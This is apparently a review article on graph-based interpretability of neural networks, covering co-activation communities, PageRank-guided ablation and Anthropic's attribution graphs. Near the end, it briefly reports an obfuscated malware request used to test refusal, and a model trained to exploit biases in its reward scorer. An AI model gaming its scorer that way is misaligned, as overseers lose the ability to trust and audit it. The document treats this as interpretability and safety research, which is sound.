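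The method would need a further change to work on a chatbot, which chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and so has no short list of classes to anchor the communities. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin work with features instead. For each layer of two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, they extract 16,384 features and build a co-activation network from a million tokens of text, which they analyse with the tools of network neuroscience. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) warns that modularity is a useful measure of a Transformer only if researchers state which graph and random baseline they are using. The clothing and CIFAR-10 results support this warning, since a score of 0.489 is much more informative when compared with 0.22.

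### Does modularity rise with accuracy?

If communities reflect learning, they should become clearer as a network trains. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, tested this with fully connected networks, saving each one at twenty points during training. For each class, they selected the 50 units in a layer with the highest average activation. They then connected pairs of units according to how often both units, on the same image, exceeded their own average activation for a class.

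For their main test, Mostafa and Mondal treated each class's selected units as a group, so they did not need Louvain. They calculated the modularity of these groups and correlated it with training accuracy over the twenty points. One unit can be among the top 50 for several classes, so they used versions of the modularity formula that allow overlap as well as the standard one. As a control, they trained the same networks on randomly shuffled labels, which leave no general pattern to learn. The table gives Pearson's correlation for the standard formula and for the unweighted overlapping version.

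| Training data | Standard, layer 1 | Standard, layer 2 | Overlapping, layer 1 | Overlapping, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Digits, shuffled labels | −0.44 | 0.46 | −0.70 | 0.36 |
| Clothing | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Clothing, shuffled labels | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Standard modularity, which Louvain maximises, is only loosely related to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between them ranged from −0.49 to 0.62 across six layers. Overlapping modularity did better, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.87 in the first five layers, but −0.37 in the last. This fits the case of "bag" and suggests that non-overlapping communities are a poor match for units associated with several classes.

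The controls weaken the result. The networks with shuffled labels never got far above the 10% accuracy of guessing, yet some of their correlations are sizeable, including a positive one of 0.43. Two quantities that both drift during training will often correlate even if they are unrelated. All twenty points also come from one training run, so the experiment can't show that the more modular of two finished networks is the more accurate.

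In *Towards semantic understanding of graph neural network layers embedding with functional semantic*, Raj and Mileo (2026) studied networks that take graphs as input. Adding layers sometimes improved accuracy while the semantic quality of the activations declined. They take this as a sign that the networks may have made correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

Mostafa and Mondal's counts of individual units are easier to interpret. In the first layer of the digit network, eight of the ten classes gained units that were among the top 50 for that class alone. If the classes are in numerical order, the pair that shared the most units with no other class at the end of training was 4 and 9, which look alike in handwriting, followed by 8 and 9, and then 3 and 5. Horta's digit communities separate 4 from 9 and 3 from 5. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks and graphs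 differ, but three groups may be too coarse a division for digits. Digits resemble each other in pairs or in chains, such as 4, 9 and 8, where 9 looks like both of the others.

### Communities from the weights

Horta avoided the network's own connections because of their layered shape, but other researchers have looked for communities in them directly, with some success.

*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) groups units into communities, one layer at a time. Each community consists of units with similar connections to the layers before and after, rather than units densely connected to each other, because units in the same layer have no connections between them. The method records whether each weight is strongly positive, strongly negative or neither. It then alternates between estimating which community each unit belongs to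 and estimating each community's typical connections, until the estimates fit the weights as well as possible.

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer by training one large network on data generated from three small, independent networks. The method found three communities in each layer, which matched the three original networks. No experiment with co-activation communities has been checked this way, because nobody knows the correct grouping of a clothing classifier's units.

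They also measured what each community does. They replaced each unit's output with its average over the training data, for all the units in a community, which removes the information those units carry, and recorded how much each of the network's outputs changed. In a network that classifies simple drawings, one community used the pixels near the top of a heart shape, and the network relied on it for "heart" and "diamond". But several communities in the same layer had similar roles, which made them hard to tell apart. The method also could not establish whether the network responded to ink in a region or to its absence.

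In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) look for densely connected groups of neurons that run across layers. They connect units in neighbouring layers with edges weighted by the absolute value of the network weight between them, and score a division into groups with the normalised cut, or n-cut. To calculate it, they divide the total weight of the edges leaving each group by the sum of its nodes' total edge weights, then add the results for all groups. For the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A lower n-cut is better, unlike modularity, where higher is better.

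The main strength of this work is its baseline. Filan and colleagues divide each trained network into twelve groups, then repeatedly shuffle the weights within each layer and divide the shuffled network in the same way. A shuffled network has the same weights in different places, so only their arrangement can explain a better score for the original. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet reliably scored better than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results. Versions of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 usually scored no better than their shuffled versions, except under certain combinations of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and pruning, which deletes small weights.

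*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a similar dependence on the data. All the pruned networks trained on clothing images had a lower n-cut than each of 320 shuffles, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 did. Five of those ten had a higher n-cut than all their own shuffles. Even the networks with lower n-cuts remained "rather monolithic", so their groups were far from separate modules.

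To investigate why groups form, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images with two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by first processing each half separately. Compared with their shuffled versions, networks trained on the second task divided into groups more cleanly, although their absolute scores did not improve. The comparison supports the idea that groups form when parts of a network do separate work.

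A group of strongly connected units may not have a function of its own. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests this by switching off groups and by generating images that activate them, then comparing the results with those for random groups of units. It finds evidence that the groups are specialised. For convolutional networks, however, Filan and colleagues leave the output classes out of the graph, so their groups contain no named nodes. The class names in a co-activation community, such as "sandal" and "sneaker", offer a first guess about what its units do.

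## Finding the neurons that matter and testing them

Communities show which units belong together, but not which ones the network depends on. To find those, Horta and colleagues use centrality, a score for how important a node is in a graph. A high score only suggests that the network depends on a unit, so they also switch units off and on and observe how the network's answers change.

### Three measures of centrality

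Weighted degree is the total weight of a node's edges, the same quantity as k in the modularity formula:

D(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. In a co-activation graph, a unit with a high degree correlates with many others.

PageRank also takes the importance of a node's neighbours into account:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j)

N is the number of nodes, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. At each step of the random walk behind PageRank, the walker follows an edge with probability d and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there.

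Take a path of three nodes, *a*–*b*–*c*, with edges of weight 1. Each end has the same score, x, and the middle has the score y. Each end receives half of the middle's score, while the middle receives the whole score of both ends:

x = 0.05 + 0.85 · y/2

y = 0.05 + 0.85 · 2x

The solution is x ≈ 0.257 and y ≈ 0.486. The degrees are 1, 2 and 1, or 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 as shares of the total, so PageRank is almost proportional to degree here.

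Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of other nodes s and t. σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The table compares the measures on the path and on the two triangles from the previous section, *abc* and *def*, joined by a single edge between *c* and *d*. The table counts each pair once.

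| Graph | Nodes | Degree share | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | *a*, *c* | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0 |
| Path | *b* | 0.500 | 0.486 | 1 |
| Triangles | *a*, *b*, *e*, *f* | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0 |
| Triangles | *c*, *d* | 0.214 | 0.208 | 6 |

Betweenness picks out *c* and *d* much more sharply, because every route from one triangle to the other passes through them. Using it on a weighted graph also requires choosing one of several ways to convert correlations into distances, so that a strong correlation counts as a short distance.

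Horta describes betweenness in his thesis but tests only degree and PageRank. Davis and colleagues use betweenness on their graphs weighted by mutual information. In a small network that classifies flowers, betweenness marked only three of the five units in the last hidden layer as central. The other two had an activation of zero, so the finding is correct, but looking at the activations would have been enough to show it.

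### Switching units off

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. To test a single unit, researchers measure the network's error with and without it. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) applied this test to two networks trained to compute a cosine, one with 20 hidden units and one with 100. The procedure removes the unit that affects the error least, ranks the remaining units again, and repeats. Some units were dispensable, but performance dropped sharply once a relevant one was removed.

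Re-ranking the units after each removal matters because units can substitute for each other. If two units do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a single round of ablation would score both as useless even though each becomes essential once the other is gone.

Horta and colleagues let the graph choose the order instead:

1. Calculate the centrality of every node.
2. Pick the node with the highest centrality, or in a separate run the lowest.
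3. Remove its unit from the network and from the graph.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy.
5. Repeat.

To remove a unit, Horta sets its weights and bias (a constant that the network adds to the unit's sum) to zero. He doesn't describe any retraining. The removals accumulate, so the accuracy after a hundred rounds is that of a network without a hundred units. The test therefore measures the effect of groups of units better than the effect of any one unit.

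| Network | Order by PageRank | Order by degree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | highest first hurts much sooner | highest first has a high impact |
| Digits | highest first hurts much sooner | both orders behave alike |
| Clothing | highest first hurts much sooner | the opposite of CIFAR-10 |

In all three networks, accuracy dropped strongly when the units with the highest PageRank scores were removed first, and stayed stable for longer when those with the lowest scores were removed first. Degree was useful on one network, uninformative on another and misleading on the third. Horta and colleagues conclude that central nodes may represent important units, and that PageRank might help to choose units for pruning.

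### Why degree and PageRank should not disagree

This difference is hard to explain because PageRank and degree usually agree on an undirected graph. Without the random jumps, the time the walker spends at each node of a connected graph is exactly proportional to the node's degree. In most graphs, the jumps change this only slightly. In *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks*, Perra and Fortunato (2008) found that PageRank is roughly proportional to degree for any damping factor, with no exception in many numerical checks.

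Horta and colleagues say that the results don't conflict, since a node with a low degree can still have a high PageRank. *Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (2024) proves that if the scores are scaled to average 1, no node's PageRank can exceed its degree. Nodes in the CIFAR-10 graph have about 92 neighbours on average, so this limit still allows a node with a below-average degree to have a PageRank well above average. But it doesn't explain why the two rankings would differ enough to reverse a result.

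Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, gives bounds on the total gap between PageRank and degree shares. Let f be the list of degree shares, π the PageRanks, and v the probabilities of jumping to each node. With ‖·‖ for the sum of absolute differences,

(1 − d)/(1 + d) · ‖v − f‖ ≤ ‖π − f‖ ≤ ‖v − f‖

At a damping factor of 0.85, the lower bound is about 8% of the upper bound. For the three-node path, the gap between the two measures is 0.027, the smallest its lower bound allows.

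PageRank and degree differ most when a graph falls into separate parts. Suppose a graph has two groups with no edges between them, and every unit has degree 50 in the first group and degree 5 in the second. All the units have the same PageRank, because the walker can change groups only by jumping, and it jumps to every node equally often. PageRank therefore measures a unit relative to its own group, rather than to the whole graph as degree does. *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues, 2017) gives a related result for large random graphs, where PageRank approaches a mixture of the jump probabilities and the degree shares, with a correction that depends on the communities.

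Co-activation graphs do have communities, so this could be part of the answer. Each unit in a large group of near-duplicates would have a high degree, yet the network could lose many of them without harm. Liu and Tian (2014), in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size*, describe a similar problem in neuroscience. When the nodes are small cubes of brain tissue, a node's degree can reflect the size of the region around it instead of its importance. Their correction ignores edges within a region and adjusts the others for region size. But communities can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 graph is as clearly divided as any of the three, with a modularity of 0.489, and its degree and PageRank results agree.

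The way Horta and colleagues calculated the scores might make the difference between the rankings harder to explain. They start every score at 1 and stop when each changes by less than 0.001 from one round to the next, but the scores of 4,012 nodes should average only 0.00025. If they ran the formula as printed with the usual damping, what remained of the starting values would typically be larger than the scores themselves. This remainder also tends to follow degree, so it would bring the rankings closer together.

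Edge direction seems a more likely explanation. Neo4j, the database that holds the graphs, stores every edge with a direction, and the formula in Horta's thesis divides by a node's "outbound links". If the program followed edges only in their stored direction, and they ran from earlier layers to later ones, PageRank would accumulate near the output, and a high score would mostly mean that a unit is in a late layer. This is a conjecture, since the published definition describes an undirected graph. Publishing the correlation between the two rankings, and the layers of the top-ranked units, would largely settle the question.

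### Missing comparisons

Any network eventually loses accuracy as its units are removed. The difference between the two removal orders shows that PageRank carries some information about which units matter for accuracy, but not how much. Measuring that would require a baseline in which units are removed at random, and Horta and colleagues describe no such run.

They also don't compare PageRank with ordinary pruning scores. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists several kinds, based on the size of the weights, how sensitive the network is to a part, or the change in loss when that part is removed. One of the simplest scores adds up the absolute weights in a filter and needs no images or graph. If this score found the same units, PageRank would add little to pruning, though the graph might still help explain what those units do.

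*NISP* (2017) ranks the units of a late layer, passes the scores back to earlier layers, prunes the network and trains it further. On two image classifiers, pruning by this ranking lost much less accuracy than pruning by the size of the weights, which in turn lost less than random pruning.

Published scores don't always beat random choice. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) tested methods that prune a network before training, and on one image dataset a method called SynFlow did no better than chance. The paper also shuffled which weights each method removed within each layer, while keeping the number the same. Accuracy held up or improved, so the methods were choosing sensible amounts to remove from each layer rather than the right weights. The same control would suit co-activation graphs, and for Horta's test it would mean removing random units from the same layers as the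 units with the highest PageRank. If accuracy fell just as fast, that would suggest PageRank was identifying which layers matter rather than which units within them.

The pruning experiment by Davis and colleagues has the same gap. They zeroed the weights and biases of units with zero activation, and plotted accuracy as they removed more of the network. Both classifiers began above 96%. They report little loss at first, then a decline that levels off at about 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three kinds of flower. Removing a unit that always outputs zero can't change the network's answer, so the flat beginning of the curve is weak evidence for their measure.

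It isn't obvious whether to prune the highest-ranked neurons or the lowest. *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning* (2025) connects neurons with similar weights and scores each neuron by the scores of its neighbours, much as PageRank does. It prunes the low-scoring neurons, treating them as peripheral or redundant. But a neuron that resembles many others is also the easiest to replace, which is a reason to prune the high-scoring ones instead. Both arguments are plausible for a co-activation graph too, and the second may explain the clothing network's results for degree.

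Researchers could check this more directly by ablating each of the CIFAR-10 graph's 4,012 units alone and classifying all 10,000 test images each time. That takes about 40 million classifications, which is feasible for a network this small. They could then correlate the losses in accuracy with PageRank, degree and the size of the weights, layer by layer.

### Switching units on

Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, had already proposed using the graph to find the most important units for each class. Horta tests this in his thesis. For each class, he finds the units in the first fully connected layer with the strongest edges to that class, activates the top *k* directly, and checks whether the network predicts that class. He tries several values of *k* because a single unit might not be enough.

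With seven units, the clothing network gave the expected answer for all ten classes, and the digit network gave it 80% of the time. Guessing would be right for about one class in ten, so this is strong evidence that the graph finds units that push the network towards a class.

The two networks may differ because the chosen layer connects directly to the output in one but not the other. Horta says that the chosen layer has no direct connection to the output, which makes the test harder. That is true of the digit network, which has three fully connected layers. The clothing network has only two, and if the second is the output layer, the chosen units feed directly into the class scores. The test is then close to checking whether units that correlate with "sandal" have positive weights to "sandal".

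Switching units on tests whether they are sufficient for an answer, while switching them off tests whether the network needs them. If seven units produce the answer "sandal" on their own, they are sufficient for it in that artificial state. No image of a sandal would activate exactly those seven and leave the rest of the layer silent, so the network may use quite different units for real sandals. If removing a unit makes the network misclassify real sandals, the network needed that unit, at least while the other units stayed as they were. Zero can also be an artificial value for a normally active unit, so Watanabe and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages when they tested communities.

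A correlation doesn't show that one unit affects another or that a unit affects the network's output. Two units can rise and fall together because both respond to the empty background around a sandal, even if neither affects the other. A later unit can't affect an earlier one in a network of this kind, but something in the image could still affect both. An early filter could correlate strongly with the output "sandal" and have no effect on it, if later layers don't use that filter.

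Horta suggests a test that would combine communities with ablation, but leaves it for later work. Removing the central units of the footwear community should reduce accuracy on the class "sandal" more than on the class "coat". This would be a better test than measuring total accuracy, because general damage to the network would affect both classes.

### Graphs from verified states

Gross and Spieker apply centrality to networks trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. They use states of the network's environment instead of test images. To select these states, they first build a model of every state the trained network can reach by following only the actions it would choose. Storm, a model checker, then calculates the exact probability that the system satisfies a stated property and returns the relevant states.

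In Gross and Spieker's main environment, a taxi collects passengers and takes them to their destinations without running out of fuel. The first passenger always makes the same journey, and later journeys are random, with four possible locations. Gross and Spieker build one graph from the states for finishing one job with probability 1, and another for finishing two. The inputs, such as the fuel level, are also nodes, so PageRank can rank them.

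| | One job | Two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 206 |
| Layer of the top-ranked hidden unit | 1 | 3 |
| Top-ranked inputs | fuel, destination (x-coordinate), jobs completed | destination, jobs completed |
| Modularity | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Probability of success without those inputs | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from an ablation in which Gross and Spieker cut the connections leading out of the top-ranked inputs and ran the model checker again. They interpret the 0.25 as the taxi choosing one of four destinations at random. But the network always takes the same action in the same state, so the taxi more likely drives to one fixed destination, which is right for a quarter of the passengers.

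This ablation gives an exact probability, which is an improvement on estimating test accuracy from a sample. But Gross and Spieker don't report cutting the low-ranked inputs for comparison. A taxi probably needs most of its inputs, including its own position, so cutting others might do just as much damage.

The one-job graph was also built from only 12 states. With so few, about one in six pairs of unrelated units would reach a correlation of 0.3 by chance, while with 206 states almost none would. Some of the difference between the graphs could therefore come from their sample sizes. The destination is a particularly odd input to rank highly, because it stays the same throughout the first job, which leaves almost no variation from which to compute a correlation. The network can still depend on a constant input, since cutting it changes every sum that includes it. The drop to 0 therefore confirms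 that the network uses these inputs, but not that PageRank can detect this use.

Gross and Spieker then split the 206 states by how much the choice of action matters. They call a state critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions differ by at least 100, which gives 22 critical states and 184 others. The top-ranked hidden unit was in layer 4 for the critical states and layer 3 for the rest. The input for whether the passenger was on board ranked among the top inputs only for the critical states. This makes sense because picking up or dropping off a passenger at the wrong moment incurs a large penalty, but 22 states is again a small sample.

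The communities barely changed, overlapping by about 97% between the two properties and 93% between critical and other states. In a second environment, the network controlling a cleaning robot has four hidden layers of 512 units. There, two properties about energy and changing rooms gave a 95% overlap and the same ranking of inputs. Gross and Spieker take the overlap in the taxi network to mean that the same regions handle both tasks. They did not test a network with random weights, which might show similar overlap because its wiring would also be the same for both sets of states.

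## Building a graph of influence between features

The edges of a co-activation graph are only correlations, so they may join units that have no effect on each other. A node may also have no single meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. If a unit in the clothing classifier were active for both sandal straps and bag handles, it would have edges to both classes, and "sandal" and "bag" would share a neighbour even if the network represented the two objects quite differently.

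Researchers at Anthropic have developed the attribution graph, which addresses both problems. Its nodes are features, which a second network learns to extract, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic dating from October 2024.

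The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write that this field differs from older methods because it aims to reconstruct the algorithm inside a network, not just to find what the network's answer was sensitive to.

### Why neurons have several meanings

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their activations can be negative:

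| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the matching entries in that concept's row, adding the products and setting a negative sum to zero. If only A is present, the tests give 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests give 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the third concept. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so its correlations with other units would mix the concepts.

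To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network with many more units, called features, than the layer they are studying, and penalise it for having many features active at once. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a few active features. In the example, it should ideally learn three features, one for each row of the table. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder to calculate how features on one side of it contribute to features on the other.

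### Making an attribution graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a "cross-layer transcoder" to replace all the MLP layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

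a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k, ℓ) a(k)

The sum runs over all layers k up to ℓ. W and D contain the transcoder's learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

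A model that runs on the transcoder's predictions drifts from the original because the errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction as an error node, which contributes to later nodes but can't be interpreted. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the normalising factors that layers divide their inputs by. Both are kept at the values the original model computed for that prompt.

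The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the input tokens, the features active on each token, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

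where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) combines the weights of all the direct routes between them. With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is linear. The contributions to a feature therefore add up to its total input, before the threshold applies.

For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and a "state" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to "Texas". They contribute 2.0 and 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.3, so the total input to "Texas" is 2.3. If its threshold is 1, "Texas" is active. Without "Dallas", the total would be 0.3 and "Texas" would be inactive.

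**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the matrix of influences is

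B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% from "Texas", while "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. Like PageRank, this measure scores a node partly by its neighbours' scores, but it follows the direction of the computation. Because the measure ignores the sign of each contribution, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer also counts as influential.

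The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes left.

People do most of the naming and grouping of features. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active and the tokens it promotes, give it a label, and group features with similar roles into a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. They also mislabelled some features. From text examples alone, they thought one arithmetic feature detected any sum ending in 5. When they checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

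To reduce the manual work, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method for forming and labelling supernodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also takes images, but human experts still work out the final circuit.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have inferred Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

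The attribution graph contains a two-step route in which "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, which contribute to features that promote saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" contribute to "say a capital" features, which also promote saying "Austin". The graph has shortcuts too, including direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" features. This suggests that Haiku infers Austin by way of Texas and also uses a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

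To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting the group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

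The researchers then replaced Texas with California by inhibiting the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is the most convincing test. Inhibiting features could change an answer just by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The result is good evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activations.

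In a joint post from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describe the same pattern, including the shortcuts, in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The pattern is therefore not unique to Haiku or to Anthropic's transcoder.

The interventions are only a partly independent test of the graph. Researchers apply a change over a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects on other features are almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. Only the indirect effects and the model's answer are likely to contradict it. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often too weak to change an answer, so they use negative values. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. One safeguard is that Lindsey and colleagues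 fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### How much of the computation the graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model and ran it without error nodes. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. This result is impressive for a replacement so different from the original, but it also shows that the features alone often cannot reproduce the answer.

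Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. One example graph, built with features that span several layers, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 and replacement was 0.37, so the multi-layer features mainly help with tracing complete paths.

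They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much this changed later features. These effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This test is much more direct than any published for the edges of a co-activation graph. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew considerably over further layers.

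Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. In one test, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph links the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but to nothing that explains why the model chose that option. The choice depends on the attention patterns, which are held fixed and so left unexplained. Researchers have started to trace attention too, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now offers graphs from the OpenMOSS project that do this.

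Other graphs consist largely of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began.

A graph of active features also leaves out features that the model has suppressed. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher can guess which prompts to compare.

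These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. One of these biases favoured following a poem with a rhyme about it. The graph linked this behaviour to features for the biases, and inhibiting those features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit. So although finding a hidden goal this way is informative, failing to find one would be only weak evidence that a model has none.

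### Compared with a co-activation graph

An attribution graph can suggest why Haiku said "Austin", but it doesn't show which US states Haiku represents in similar ways. A co-activation graph can show this kind of similarity, such as a classifier using similar units for "shirt" and "coat". It doesn't show how the classifier reached its answer for a particular image of a shirt.

| | Co-activation graph | Attribution graph |
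|---|---|---|
| Inputs | many | one |
| Nodes | neurons, filters, output classes | active features, input tokens, error nodes, possible outputs |
| Edges | undirected correlations | directed contributions |
| Negative relations | dropped | kept between active features |
| Nodes with names at the start | output classes | input and output tokens |
| Preparation | run the network on the inputs | train a transcoder, then run the network |

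Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100 AI chip would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers only need to train it once per model, but reading each graph also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, an experienced person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours.

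Correlating every pair of features would also take a lot of computation, because there are so many pairs. The 30 million features for Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, compared with 8 million pairs for Horta's CIFAR-10 graph. Deng and Jin's co-activation networks of Gemma 3 features each cover a single layer, so each has only about 134 million pairs. Their nodes should be less polysemantic than neurons, but their edges still show association rather than influence.

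In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) make a rare direct comparison of influence and association. They built attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour by changing either features chosen from the graph or the same number chosen by co-activation. Changing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often than changing those chosen by co-activation. It also corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone.

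This supports using contributions to decide which features to change, and the annotators did not know which images came from an intervention. However, Mazur and colleagues emphasise less damage as the advantage over co-activation, rather than more corrected colours. Each graph explains only one feature at one position and one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes on an H100.

### Combining many inputs

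The joint post compares an attribution graph to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on one run. A graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers, but not its general method for addition. The post lists merging graphs from many prompts as future work.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features contribute to the result of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from a network's activations. It compares the resulting graphs for 100 prompts. The graphs differ in their peripheral features but share a core: the features that best predict the probe's result appear 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. This is encouraging, but a random feature is an easy comparison because most features are rarely active. Comparing the core with other common features would show more clearly whether the core is specific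 to the concept.

Another approach is to find features with a fixed connection and then check how often they are active together. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "virtual weight" V(i, j) for the direct connection from feature i to feature j, which is the same for every input. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, including many that are never active together. Connections between those features probably have no effect in practice. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

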